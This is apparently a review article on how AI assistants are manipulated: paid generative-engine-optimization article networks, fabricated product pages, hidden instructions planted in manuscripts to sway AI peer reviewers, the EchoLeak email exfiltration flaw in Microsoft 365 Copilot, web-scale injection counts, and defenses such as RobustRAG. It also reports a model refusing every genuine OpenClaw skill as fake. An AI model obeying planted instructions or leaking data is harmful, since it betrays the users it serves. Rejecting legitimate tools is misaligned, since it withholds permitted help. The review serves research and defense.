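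Changing the surrounding software had even less predictable effects. With the standard setup of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the overall rate fell for DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7, but the success rate of forged authority on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 27% to 59%. The study did not identify which part of the setup caused these changes. A defense that works in tests with one model may therefore not work with another.

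### Rejecting software that exists

All the products planted in the main test were invented, so a model that dismissed every unfamiliar name would have scored perfectly. The Pravda audit by Alyukov and colleagues had the same weakness. The product study also did not measure whether the defensive prompt made models reject genuine products.

The researchers also ran a small separate test for excessive suspicion. OpenClaw users can install add-ons, called skills, for tasks such as booking travel or running a payroll. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend skills in ten situations. When all the search results were real, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini gave a reasonable answer every time.

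Shown three fabricated pages praising an invented skill, Claude again refused in all ten situations. GPT-5.4 mini recommended the skill in all ten and gave the command to install it. The researchers repeated the attack in 18 situations covering OpenClaw and two similar systems. GPT-5.4 mini accepted the fake skill in 17, the newer GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude in none.

GPT-5.4 mini resisted almost every attack in the main test, but that resistance does not carry over to new kinds of software. A model relying on its training would know many established password managers and supplements to recommend instead, but probably few OpenClaw skills. The hot-dog hoax exploited a similar data void. Claude's refusals may have a related cause, since a product that became known after a model's training can look much like an invented one. Claude did not wrongly reject any of 11 other genuine tools in similar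 checks, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

Whether such suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are and how much damage they do. If one in 20 unfamiliar skills is fake, a model that rejects them all blocks 19 genuine skills for every fake. That is worthwhile only if installing a fake does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a genuine skill, which could well be true of a skill that runs a payroll but is unlikely for one that only reads flight prices. Claude's answers were partly consistent with this reasoning. In four situations where the skill could only read information, Claude no longer rejected OpenClaw, although it still gave no useful answer in three of them.

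## A paid network that writes articles for AI assistants to cite

Chen and colleagues themselves put their fabricated pages into the search results. A seller who wants the same advantage can pay a generative engine optimization agency to publish articles about its product where assistants are likely to find them. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured one such operation in China, where vendors advertise the service openly and more than 700 million people have used generative AI. They traced the operation from the accounts that publish the articles to the answers that cite them.

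### Two articles for a company that does not exist

The articles look like ordinary posts, and the accounts don't reveal who pays them. The researchers therefore ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor. Accounts published them on Bilibili, a video site that also carries articles, and on 360kuai, a platform run by a search company. These were the only articles in the study that the researchers knew were paid for.

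Every paid article has to name its client, and each account wrote for several clients, so the researchers could use client names to find more accounts. They had a language model list the companies and products that the two accounts' other articles seemed to promote, judging by their titles. They removed famous brands and generic names, then searched the platforms for the rest. The accounts they found this way supplied more names to search for. The researchers also used client names from Bilibili to search a third platform, Baidu's Baijiahao.

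An obscure brand can also have genuine fans, so the researchers counted an account as part of the network only if it had been active since 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. The signs were promoting two or more clients, using the same or a similar title as another account writing about the same client, and writing about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. In total, 3,755 accounts met these criteria. The researchers collected the articles of 2,016 of them, excluded 31 genuine news outlets, and analyzed the remaining 1,985.

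To test the rule, one person read the complete article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts and classified 65 as network accounts and seven as ordinary ones. The rule accepted 60 of the 65, but also five of the seven:

precision = 60 / (60 + 5) = 92.3%, recall = 60 / 65 = 92.3%

Accepting all 72 accounts would have given a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%. So although the test shows that the rule finds most network accounts, it shows almost nothing about how well the rule excludes ordinary ones. Tang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the sample is too small to measure that.

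The timing of the posts is better evidence of coordination. For 98 of 175 lesser-known clients on Bilibili, accounts posted about the client in the same weeks more often than expected by chance. The result held when the researchers excluded accounts that the rule had accepted only because they posted at the same time as others. They also found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that repeatedly used the same titles, with a median delay of 32 minutes between matching posts.

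It is less clear that a single company runs the whole network. Since 2025, articles advertising optimization services have appeared on 264 of the accounts, so the network may be a pool of accounts that several agencies hire.

### What the accounts publish

Tang and colleagues classified 466,357 articles as placements, their term for paid promotion. Only 11% of these name an identified client in the title. Software labeled about half by the format of the title and most of the others with a text classifier. A human annotator agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e expected by chance, was 0.52:

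κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Solving for p_e gives 77%, so chance alone would produce most of the 89% agreement. The total is therefore a rough estimate. The researchers call their counts lower bounds because the search missed many accounts, including an estimated third of those it could have reached on Bilibili. But the counts are lower bounds only if the researchers missed more articles than they included by mistake.

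The network mainly advertises ordinary products, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, pornography and counterfeit goods. Consumer goods made up 36% of the placements for lesser-known clients, health products 17% and financial services 14%. Many accounts have names that sound like news outlets, but the median Bilibili account had nine followers. The articles must therefore reach people mainly through search engines and assistants.

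Rankings and buying guides rose from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. This is consistent with agencies starting to write for assistants, but people who use ordinary search engines also click on rankings.

### Three ways to count the cited pages

The researchers then put nine shopping questions, such as which road-bike brand is best, to nine assistants, usually three times each. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that could still be opened. Nobody can tell from a page alone whether someone paid for it, so they used three ways of counting paid pages.

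At the strict level, a page counts only if a known network account wrote it, so only pages on the three platforms they had searched can qualify. The extended level adds pages on other sites whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account. The broad level adds every page that mentions the client at all. The table shows what percentage of each assistant's cited pages count at each level, and what percentage of its answers to the same questions named the client.

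| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18 | 22 | 38 | 74 |
| Metaso | 5 | 8 | 25 | 69 |
| Gemini | 2 | 4 | 18 | 59 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 16 | 26 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0 | 2 | 15 | 26 |
| 360 AI Search | 1 | 7 | 15 | 44 |
| Google AI Mode | 0 | 5 | 13 | 26 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2 | 3 | 13 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 2 | 5 | 33 |
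| All pages together | 4.5 | 7.2 | 20 | 43 |

The range of 4.5% to 20% therefore corresponds to about 70 to 316 pages. Roughly 200 of the 316 qualify only because they mention the client, which an independent review of a bicycle would also do. The paper's conclusion that every assistant cites the network's articles is too strong for ChatGPT, which cited no page at the strict or extended level. The researchers also queried ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces, using models from 2024 and 2025, so these rows are weak evidence of how the current products behave.

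The shares also apply only to questions the network was trying to influence, since the researchers based the questions' wording on its article titles. As with the Pravda audits, the share across all the questions people ask is unknown and surely much lower.

Wenxin's share is high because Baidu runs both the assistant and Baijiahao, the platform that supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations. The assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had written for the clients in these questions, but only four of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili. An article on Baijiahao benefits from the platform's standing with Baidu's search, although no editor has reviewed it.

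In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming a client, a bicycle brand, between June 2024 and September 2026. Many described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among manufacturers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers, and Gemini repeated it from a network article on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

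### Why 52% does not measure the effect of the articles

For a second test, the researchers selected 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's product category. They compared how often the answers mentioned the client and a leading brand outside the network. The client appeared in 52% of the 334 answers and the leading brand in 68%. This 16-point difference is uncertain because there were only 14 questions, and the data are compatible with anything from the client being 37 points behind to 7 points ahead.

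The 52% sounds like a success for the agency, but the effect of its articles would be

effect = p(client named | articles published) − p(client named | no articles published)

The study measured only how often the assistants named the clients with the articles in place, which was 52% of answers. The articles added two percentage points if the assistants would have named these clients in half of the answers anyway, but 42 points if they would have named them in only 10%. Assistants may have named some clients without the articles, because some have independent coverage, and a company that can afford a long campaign probably also has customers, shops and real reviews. Comparing the clients with category leaders does not show how often this would have happened, because a famous brand is a poor stand-in for a lesser-known one that buys no articles.

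Other results are mixed on whether the network's pages led assistants to name its clients. Wenxin and Metaso cited the network most and also named its clients most often on the same questions. Across all the assistants, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned the client and 15% of the time otherwise. But those pages include genuine coverage, and an assistant that already tends to name a brand may also search for it. ChatGPT named the clients in 26% of its answers without citing any page identified as the network's.

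Tang and colleagues found no relationship between how many articles a client published and how often assistants named it, either among the 14 clients or among 40 others in a separate test. If the articles had a strong effect, clients that published more should have been named more often. Assistants named the clients in at least 79% of answers in five product categories and in at most 17% in four others. The articles could still have an effect, since the first few might account for most of it. But the results suggest that a client who pays for twice as many articles should not expect twice as many mentions.

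The network had also published articles defending a stock-advice firm. When the researchers asked whether the firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers still mentioned that regulators had penalized it.

The fictitious company could have provided a test as clean as the hot-dog hoax, but the paper doesn't report one.

### What controlled experiments add

Experiments can supply the missing comparison by changing only one page. Aggarwal and colleagues did this in a paper, first released in November 2023, that introduced the term "generative engine optimization". According to Martinez (2026) in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 10,000 queries, each with the top five Google results. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and measured the share of the answer attributed to it, giving more weight to earlier passages.

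Adding quotations raised this share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Marketers often present this result as a promise of up to 40% more visibility in ChatGPT. Adding statistics or references also helped, while repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered the share to 17.7%. The added statistics did not have to be true. The five shares add up to 100%, so when one source gains, others lose. Adding references to the pages raised the fifth-ranked source's share by 115% and lowered the first-ranked source's share by 30%.

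In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) of ETH Zurich set up web pages for cameras that do not exist and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm. With ordinary advertising text, Copilot recommended the fictitious camera in 34.0% of answers. When they added text meant to manipulate the model, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

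Only the text on the page changed, so that text caused the 25-point increase. However, the text was mostly instructions to the model, whereas the Chinese network publishes ordinary prose. The questions also named the researchers' website, because its pages ranked too low for Copilot to find otherwise. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so the results are for an older version of the product.

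In a further experiment with four rival listings, each seller gained by manipulating the model, however many others were already doing so. But when all four did it, every seller did worse than if none had, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example with two bookshops, an assistant recommends each shop in 60% of its answers if neither interferes and in 40% if both do. If only one interferes, the assistant recommends that shop in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%. Each shop therefore gains 20 percentage points by interfering, whatever the other does, but if both interfere, each ends up 20 points lower than if neither had.

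Martinez reviewed 45 studies published up to July 2026 and found strong evidence that changing a page can change a model's answer once the model has been given the page. None of the studies showed an effect that lasted and held across several products, either on whether assistants find a page or on what users do afterward. Some rewrites that make a page more likely to be cited also make it harder to retrieve.

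As in the Reddit study, the overall effect depends on how often assistants retrieve an article and how much it changes the answer when they do. Laboratory tests measure only the change in the answer. The Chinese study, which appeared after the survey, shows that assistants retrieve such articles in ordinary use, at least for the questions the network targets. Multiplying the laboratory figures by those from the Chinese study would not give a reliable estimate of the overall effect, because they come from different texts, models and products.

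A demonstration on Chinese television comes closest to testing the whole sequence. On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights program featured a paid service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Like the hot-dog hoax, this shows that the method can work, but not how often.

### Where marketing ends

Most people who write a web page hope to influence someone. A library, for example, wants assistants to repeat its opening hours. An assistant can use a page only if it finds it, so honest publishers have a good reason to learn how assistants search. Their readers benefit too. A clear page with the current hours fills a gap that a rival might otherwise fill with a false notice, and a small bookshop with an excellent stock of used books deserves a mention as much as a chain does. If only dishonest publishers learned how assistants search,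 assistants would be left with their text.

Google (2026) published a guide for such publishers in May. Google advises them to write for human readers, offer something other pages lack, such as a first-hand review, and make sure its software can read the page. Google says they don't need to create special files for AI systems, cut their text into small pieces, or include every phrase people might search for. Google benefits if publishers follow this advice, because it wants good pages to index, but most of the advice would improve a website even if assistants did not exist.

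Honest and dishonest publishers can use the same techniques. Quotations and statistics can inform readers, but a publisher can also add them only to get a model to cite the page. Nestaas and colleagues point out that when someone asks for "the best and cheapest smartphones", a model is likely to recommend a shop that claims to sell them, even if the claim is false. Conventional search optimization encourages publishers to match the words people search for, so a filter could not treat the match itself as suspicious.

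Martinez proposes judging content by whether it is true, keeps the original meaning if it is a rewrite, discloses its source, and contains no hidden instructions. By this standard, the bookshop may describe its stock on its own website in whatever words are easiest for assistants to use. If it ranks itself first among the city's bookshops, the ranking may be unfair, but readers can see who made it. If it pays 20 accounts to pose as satisfied customers, it fails the disclosure test even if every sentence is true.

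Disclosure is especially important because neither the model nor the reader can treat 20 articles from one shop as a single source without knowing who paid for them. The objection to undisclosed payment doesn't depend on how many of the network's claims were false, which Tang and colleagues did not check. It applies less clearly to the clients, since a company may buy "distribution" without knowing how its agency provides it.

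### Google's spam policy

On May 15, 2026, the day it released the guide, Google also changed its definition of spam to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as well as attempts to rank highly. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification that the existing rules apply to all of Google Search. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connects the change with the BBC's investigation.

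Several of the rules apply to a network like the Chinese one. The policy forbids publishing large numbers of unoriginal pages mainly to influence rankings, republishing other sites' content without adding anything, and filling forums with spam. It also forbids hidden text. It allows paid links if the publisher marks them in the page's code so that they don't improve the linked page's ranking. A site that breaks the rules may appear lower in the results or disappear from them.

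Google is less definite about paid praise without a link. Its guide calls seeking "inauthentic mentions" less helpful than it might seem, which is advice about effectiveness rather than a ban. Creating a separate page for every likely wording of a question is spam if the publisher does it "primarily" to manipulate rankings or AI answers, but Google can only infer that purpose from what it sees. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google has also warned against self-serving ranked lists.

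The policy binds only those who want to appear in Google's results. It doesn't govern what Wenxin or DeepSeek retrieves, and a network that those assistants cite can do without its place on Google.

### China's measures

China approaches the problem through advertising law, which applies wherever an article appears. According to Tang and colleagues, Article 14 of the Advertising Law requires that people be able to recognize advertising, and a guide issued by the market regulator in August 2024 applies this to online content that promotes a product without an advertising label. Under these rules, an unlabeled paid article is covert advertising even if it is accurate.

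On April 30, 2026, after the television program in March, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. In its second bulletin, on September 2, the regulator described malicious marketing through generative engine optimization as a form of data poisoning.

Tang and colleagues say that these actions target individual vendors and articles, and recommend targeting agencies and pools of accounts instead. Almost 200 accounts may write for one client, so deleting a few articles changes little. The paper similarly recommends that platforms look for groups of accounts that keep promoting the same unrelated clients on the same days. This pattern is harder to disguise than an article's title or format. Platforms can detect it by comparing accounts, which a model reading a single article cannot do.

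### What is known about enforcement

Google has published no figures on how many sites it has penalized for manipulating AI answers. Since April 2026 it has been able to penalize a site manually based on reports from the public. According to a participant's notes from an event in Barcelona, reported in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026), Google staff said the company was releasing more spam updates because there was so much new content, and that it now used AI to catch more spam. They also said that Google filters out 40 billion spam pages a day, but this is an old figure for search as a whole.

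One of Google's rules, the site reputation policy, has become weaker in Europe. It covers outside articles that a well-known website hosts mainly because the site ranks well, such as a page about casinos on a medical site. Google can still penalize such pages by hand, but since August 2026 these penalties no longer affect results in the European Economic Area. In that region, Google may instead rank that part of the site separately from the rest.

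The Chinese study found that in October, five months after Google clarified its policy, 3% of the pages cited by AI Overviews and 5% of those cited by AI Mode were attributable to the network at the extended level. These shares are much lower than Wenxin's 22%, but that may not be due to the policy. Nobody measured Google's shares before May, and its systems may find fewer pages from Chinese platforms.

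In China, the network kept publishing but changed its style. The number of Bilibili accounts posting placements each month did not fall after the broadcast. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its example, and the share of placements with titles that announce a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The paper reports no fines or account closures, and its data cannot show whether the agencies changed their titles to avoid attention or because their clients wanted something new.

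The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, around the time of the regulator's second bulletin, its accounts switched to other formats. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers about bicycles were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing.

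## Instructions hidden in documents that a model is asked to read

The paid bicycle articles work by making claims, and an assistant that repeats them has relied on the wrong source. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone places in a document so that a model reading it follows that instruction instead of the user's. In the library's case, someone could post a false notice on the public wiki that the branch closes on Easter Monday. An attacker could also add an injection to the same page, instructing the assistant to send every visitor to the rival bookshop, without making any false statement about the library.

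An assistant would be useless if it ignored every claim in a document, but it could ignore nearly every instruction in one and remain almost as useful. The exceptions are cases where the user wants the instructions followed, such as when the assistant is asked to follow a recipe or handle the requests in an email. Developers therefore have a fairly definite behavior to train against, which may be why hidden instructions almost never worked in the SearchGEO product test while false evidence often did.

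Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in their February 2023 paper *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that an outsider could steer an application by planting text where the application was likely to retrieve it. Until then, researchers had mostly worried about users who typed manipulative instructions themselves.

### Why databases have a cure and language models do not

Older websites often built a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it. If a form asked for a name and the visitor typed a piece of a command instead, the database carried it out. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language the commands are written in. Parameterized queries prevent it. The website sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so whatever the visitor types is treated as a name and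 not as part of the command.

A language model has no such blank, so David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using permissions the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises making attacks less likely and less damaging (the next section describes some designs for this), and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

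SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases. Safe defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. David C fears the same will happen with prompt injection, since companies are now adding language models to most of their applications.

### Eighteen manuscripts

In peer review, researchers judge one another's manuscripts for scientific journals and conferences. The number of manuscripts has grown quickly, and some reviewers give the work to a chatbot, often against the rules.

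In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for favorable reviews. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most of the papers were about computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or extremely small type that human readers would overlook.

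In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Zhicheng Lin (2025) counted 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention, which would have made the review look balanced. Lin found no cases on four other preprint websites or among published papers.

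The count is a lower bound, because authors could submit a manuscript with hidden text to a conference, where the public cannot see it, and post a clean version online. Lin also infers from the nearly identical wording that authors copied the instructions from one another. This is probably right, since some of the instructions match word for word over several sentences. But he found the papers by searching for known phrases, which misses authors who wrote instructions in their own words.

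### The authors' defense

A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and announced the paper's withdrawal from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A Waseda professor defended the practice to Nikkei Asia as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this view the hidden text could affect only reviewers who broke the rules.

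Lin replies that an author setting a genuine trap would ask for something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as a review of a different paper. The instructions in all 18 manuscripts favored the author. They would also have made poor traps, because a favorable review written by a chatbot looks much like any other favorable review. An author who received one would not know whether a chatbot had written it and would have no reason to complain.

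ICML's organizers responded to the authors' defense on July 11, 2025, in a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics*. They called such hidden text scientific misconduct even though their reviewers were not allowed to use language models. They compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer must not accept it. The comparison rebuts the authors' defense but doesn't clear the reviewers, since the hidden text has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper personally.

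### Whether the hidden text raised scores

Finding these instructions does not show that any of them worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested hidden text of the same kind in two papers with GPT-4o, repeating the review five times. The model still listed weaknesses, and its ratings had little room to rise because they averaged 8.3 and 8 without the text. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested 1,441 papers and found an average rating of 7.21 with hidden instructions, about 0.35 higher than without them.

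Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reported much larger effects. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. GPT-5 mini rated 54% of the papers good enough to accept, and 43% of the human reviewers' ratings were at that level. The model's share rose to 100% with an added line asking for high scores and fell to 0% with one asking for low scores.

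Four other models always filled in the review form correctly. Without any added line, they favored acceptance for 85 to 99% of the papers, so the request for low scores is the better test for them. It also reduced the share to zero. Three models barely reacted to either line, but 56 to 70% of their ratings were numbers that were not on the form. They were probably poor at following any instruction, including the reviewer's.

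These results probably overstate the effect of hidden text in a real manuscript. Keuper placed the line at the start of the user's message, directly before the paper, where a model could easily treat it as the reviewer's own instruction.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hid the instruction in the manuscripts. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers from three past conferences, once as submitted and once with the hidden text. The researchers then examined the papers that a model had rated below 8, the score for "accept" on ICLR's scale. The table gives percentages for nine of the models on roughly 300 papers from ICLR 2025. The last column, the first multiplied by the third, is the share of all the papers that the hidden text raised to 8 or more.

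| Model | Rated below 8 without hidden text | Of these, rating rose | Of these, rose to 8 or more | Rose to 8 or more, of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 74.3 | 62.6 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.3 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
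| Qwen3 235B | 11.4 | 29.4 | 26.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hidden text led Gemini 3 Flash to raise its rating to 8 or more for nearly two thirds of the papers it had rated lower, but there were only about 40 such papers. It had rated the other 87% at 8 or more without any hidden text. ICLR had accepted about three quarters of the sampled papers, so some of these high ratings were deserved. Still, a conference that relied on Gemini would have more trouble with its tendency to rate papers too highly than with its susceptibility to hidden instructions.

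The results also varied between conferences, and the study does not explain why. Among papers it had initially rated low, GPT-4o mini raised 94% to a score of 8 or more for a 2022 conference and 92% for ICLR 2023, but only 26% for ICLR 2025.

The smallest effects may be due to chance. Li and colleagues did not repeat the reviews of the clean papers, so a rise in 7 to 9% of cases is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the hidden instructions at all. Their claim that hidden text softens criticism has the same problem. The number of negative remarks fell in 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews and 49% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but two reviews of the same paper rarely contain exactly the same number, so chance alone could make it fall in nearly half of the pairs.

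None of these studies measured whether hidden text gets a paper accepted. ICLR papers usually have three or four reviewers, so one inflated rating may not change the decision, especially if the other reviewers read the paper themselves.

### Conferences forbid hidden instructions, then use them

ICML's organizers learned of the practice in 2025, after they had decided which papers to accept, and found it in a handful of the accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about to start and the authors had probably booked their travel.

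The rules for 2026 are stricter. ICLR classified hidden instructions as misconduct. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the organizers reject all of an author's submissions if one contains an injection, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. The ICML rule covers any text that authors insert to manipulate a language model, so it seems to forbid even hidden text meant only to catch reviewers who use one.

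The organizers set such a trap themselves. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they hid an instruction in every submitted paper, asking a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. For each paper, software drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the number of possible pairs was

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

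A reviewer who writes without AI is therefore very unlikely to use both phrases by accident. The organizers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review, and a person also checked every flagged review.

They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Of these reviewers, 506 had submitted 795 flagged reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Many authors have to review other papers in return for submitting their own. This applied to 398 of the 506, and ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The real number of violations was probably higher, because the method mainly catches people who give the whole file to a chatbot and paste its answer into the form.

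The organizers also tested the trap shortly before the submission deadline, and most of the leading models included the phrases more than 80% of the time. GPT-5.4 resisted almost completely in the study by Li and colleagues, but the hidden instructions there demanded praise, which conflicts with the reviewer's request for a review in a way that including two phrases does not. A model trained to resist harmful instructions may therefore still readily follow harmless ones from the same source. The organizers didn't name the models they tested, so the comparison is uncertain.

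NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted the method for 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for it, saying that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer had noticed the hidden text in a paper, assumed that its authors had written it, and rejected the paper, but he changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second one. When reviewers asked, the organizers told them not to penalize the papers, but a reviewer who doesn't ask could still punish innocent authors. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

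ICML's trap is what the Waseda professor claimed to have set. It exposes reviewers who use AI, and the authors gain nothing from it.

### An email that could expose company files

In peer review, hidden instructions can at worst produce a misleading text, but an assistant that can also read private files may reveal their contents. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described such a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an attacker could have obtained confidential data just by sending an employee an email.

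The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* explains that the danger arose when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary business question and it retrieved the attacker's email along with the company's files. The data at risk included contracts, legal documents, financial records and internal messages. A false claim in the same email could at most have led Copilot to give the employee a wrong answer.

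The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May 2025, before publication, so customers did not have to act. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the company said that nobody had used it in a real attack. EchoLeak therefore shows only what an injection could have done to a widely used product. The repair fixes this particular flaw but does not give the model a way to separate instructions from data.

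### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, with a fourth researcher, Giancarlo Pellegrino, measured how common such text is on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 typical phrases. Many matches came from harmless pages, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches and kept only text that addressed a machine as an instruction. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages:

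9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

This figure is a minimum for these pages, because the search missed unusual wording and most languages other than English, and could not find text that a website shows only to AI systems.

Page counts can also overstate how widespread these instructions are, because one website may put the same line on thousands of pages. The 9,676 pages belonged to 285 hosts. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instances, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The table shows the purposes of these instances. The shares add up to more than 100% because some instances have more than one purpose.

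| Apparent purpose | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system, for instance with meaningless output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secret information | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of these instructions seem to come from website owners who object to software collecting their pages. Attempts to win favor were less common, and only 48 instances promoted a job applicant. Attempts to steal information, as EchoLeak would have allowed, were very rare. About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code.

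Khodayari and colleagues call the instructions highly durable because, among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an instruction in that copy. This shows that many of the instructions are old, but not how long a typical one lasts, because the sample excluded pages that had removed theirs before October 2025. About a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements could no longer be found by January 2026.

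The researchers then asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each containing a different instruction. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's complete response. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, and 8% when a small model read plain text. For the two commercial models, it was 0.6% across all formats. In six runs, a model identified the injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

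Resistance is only part of the reason the average is low. Some models failed to produce a summary because the input was too long, which happened in a quarter of the runs with complete server responses. Plain text leaves out comments and other undisplayed parts, so an instruction placed there would not have reached the model.

At these rates, if an agent reads 20 random pages to answer a question, the chance that at least one contains an injection is about 20 × 8 in a million, or 0.016%. If the model obeyed 3.9% of the time, an injection would affect about one answer in 160,000. Google has reported that malicious injections in Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the share of affected answers would remain small even after several such increases.

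The calculation does not apply to documents written by people who expect a model to read them and have something to gain. A recruiter's AI assistant reads CVs from people who want the job, and an AI reviewer reads papers by people who want them accepted. The share of such documents that contain hidden instructions could be far higher than on the web, and the public never sees most of these documents.

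## Designs that limit what one document can change

A large number of genuine passages is not enough to protect an answer. In the most robust design that Korn tested, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded even though the one false document was competing with about 2,600 genuine passages. In earlier tests, blocking forum pages or adding a warning to the prompt stopped only some of the attacks. Other designs use the software around the model to limit a single document's effect. RobustRAG limits how much one passage can contribute to an answer, and CaMeL limits what an agent can do after reading one.

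### Ten separate answers and a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which normally shows the model one passage at a time. If the retriever finds ten passages, the software asks the question ten times, with a different passage each time. The model can reply "I don't know" if a passage doesn't help. The software then combines the replies, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

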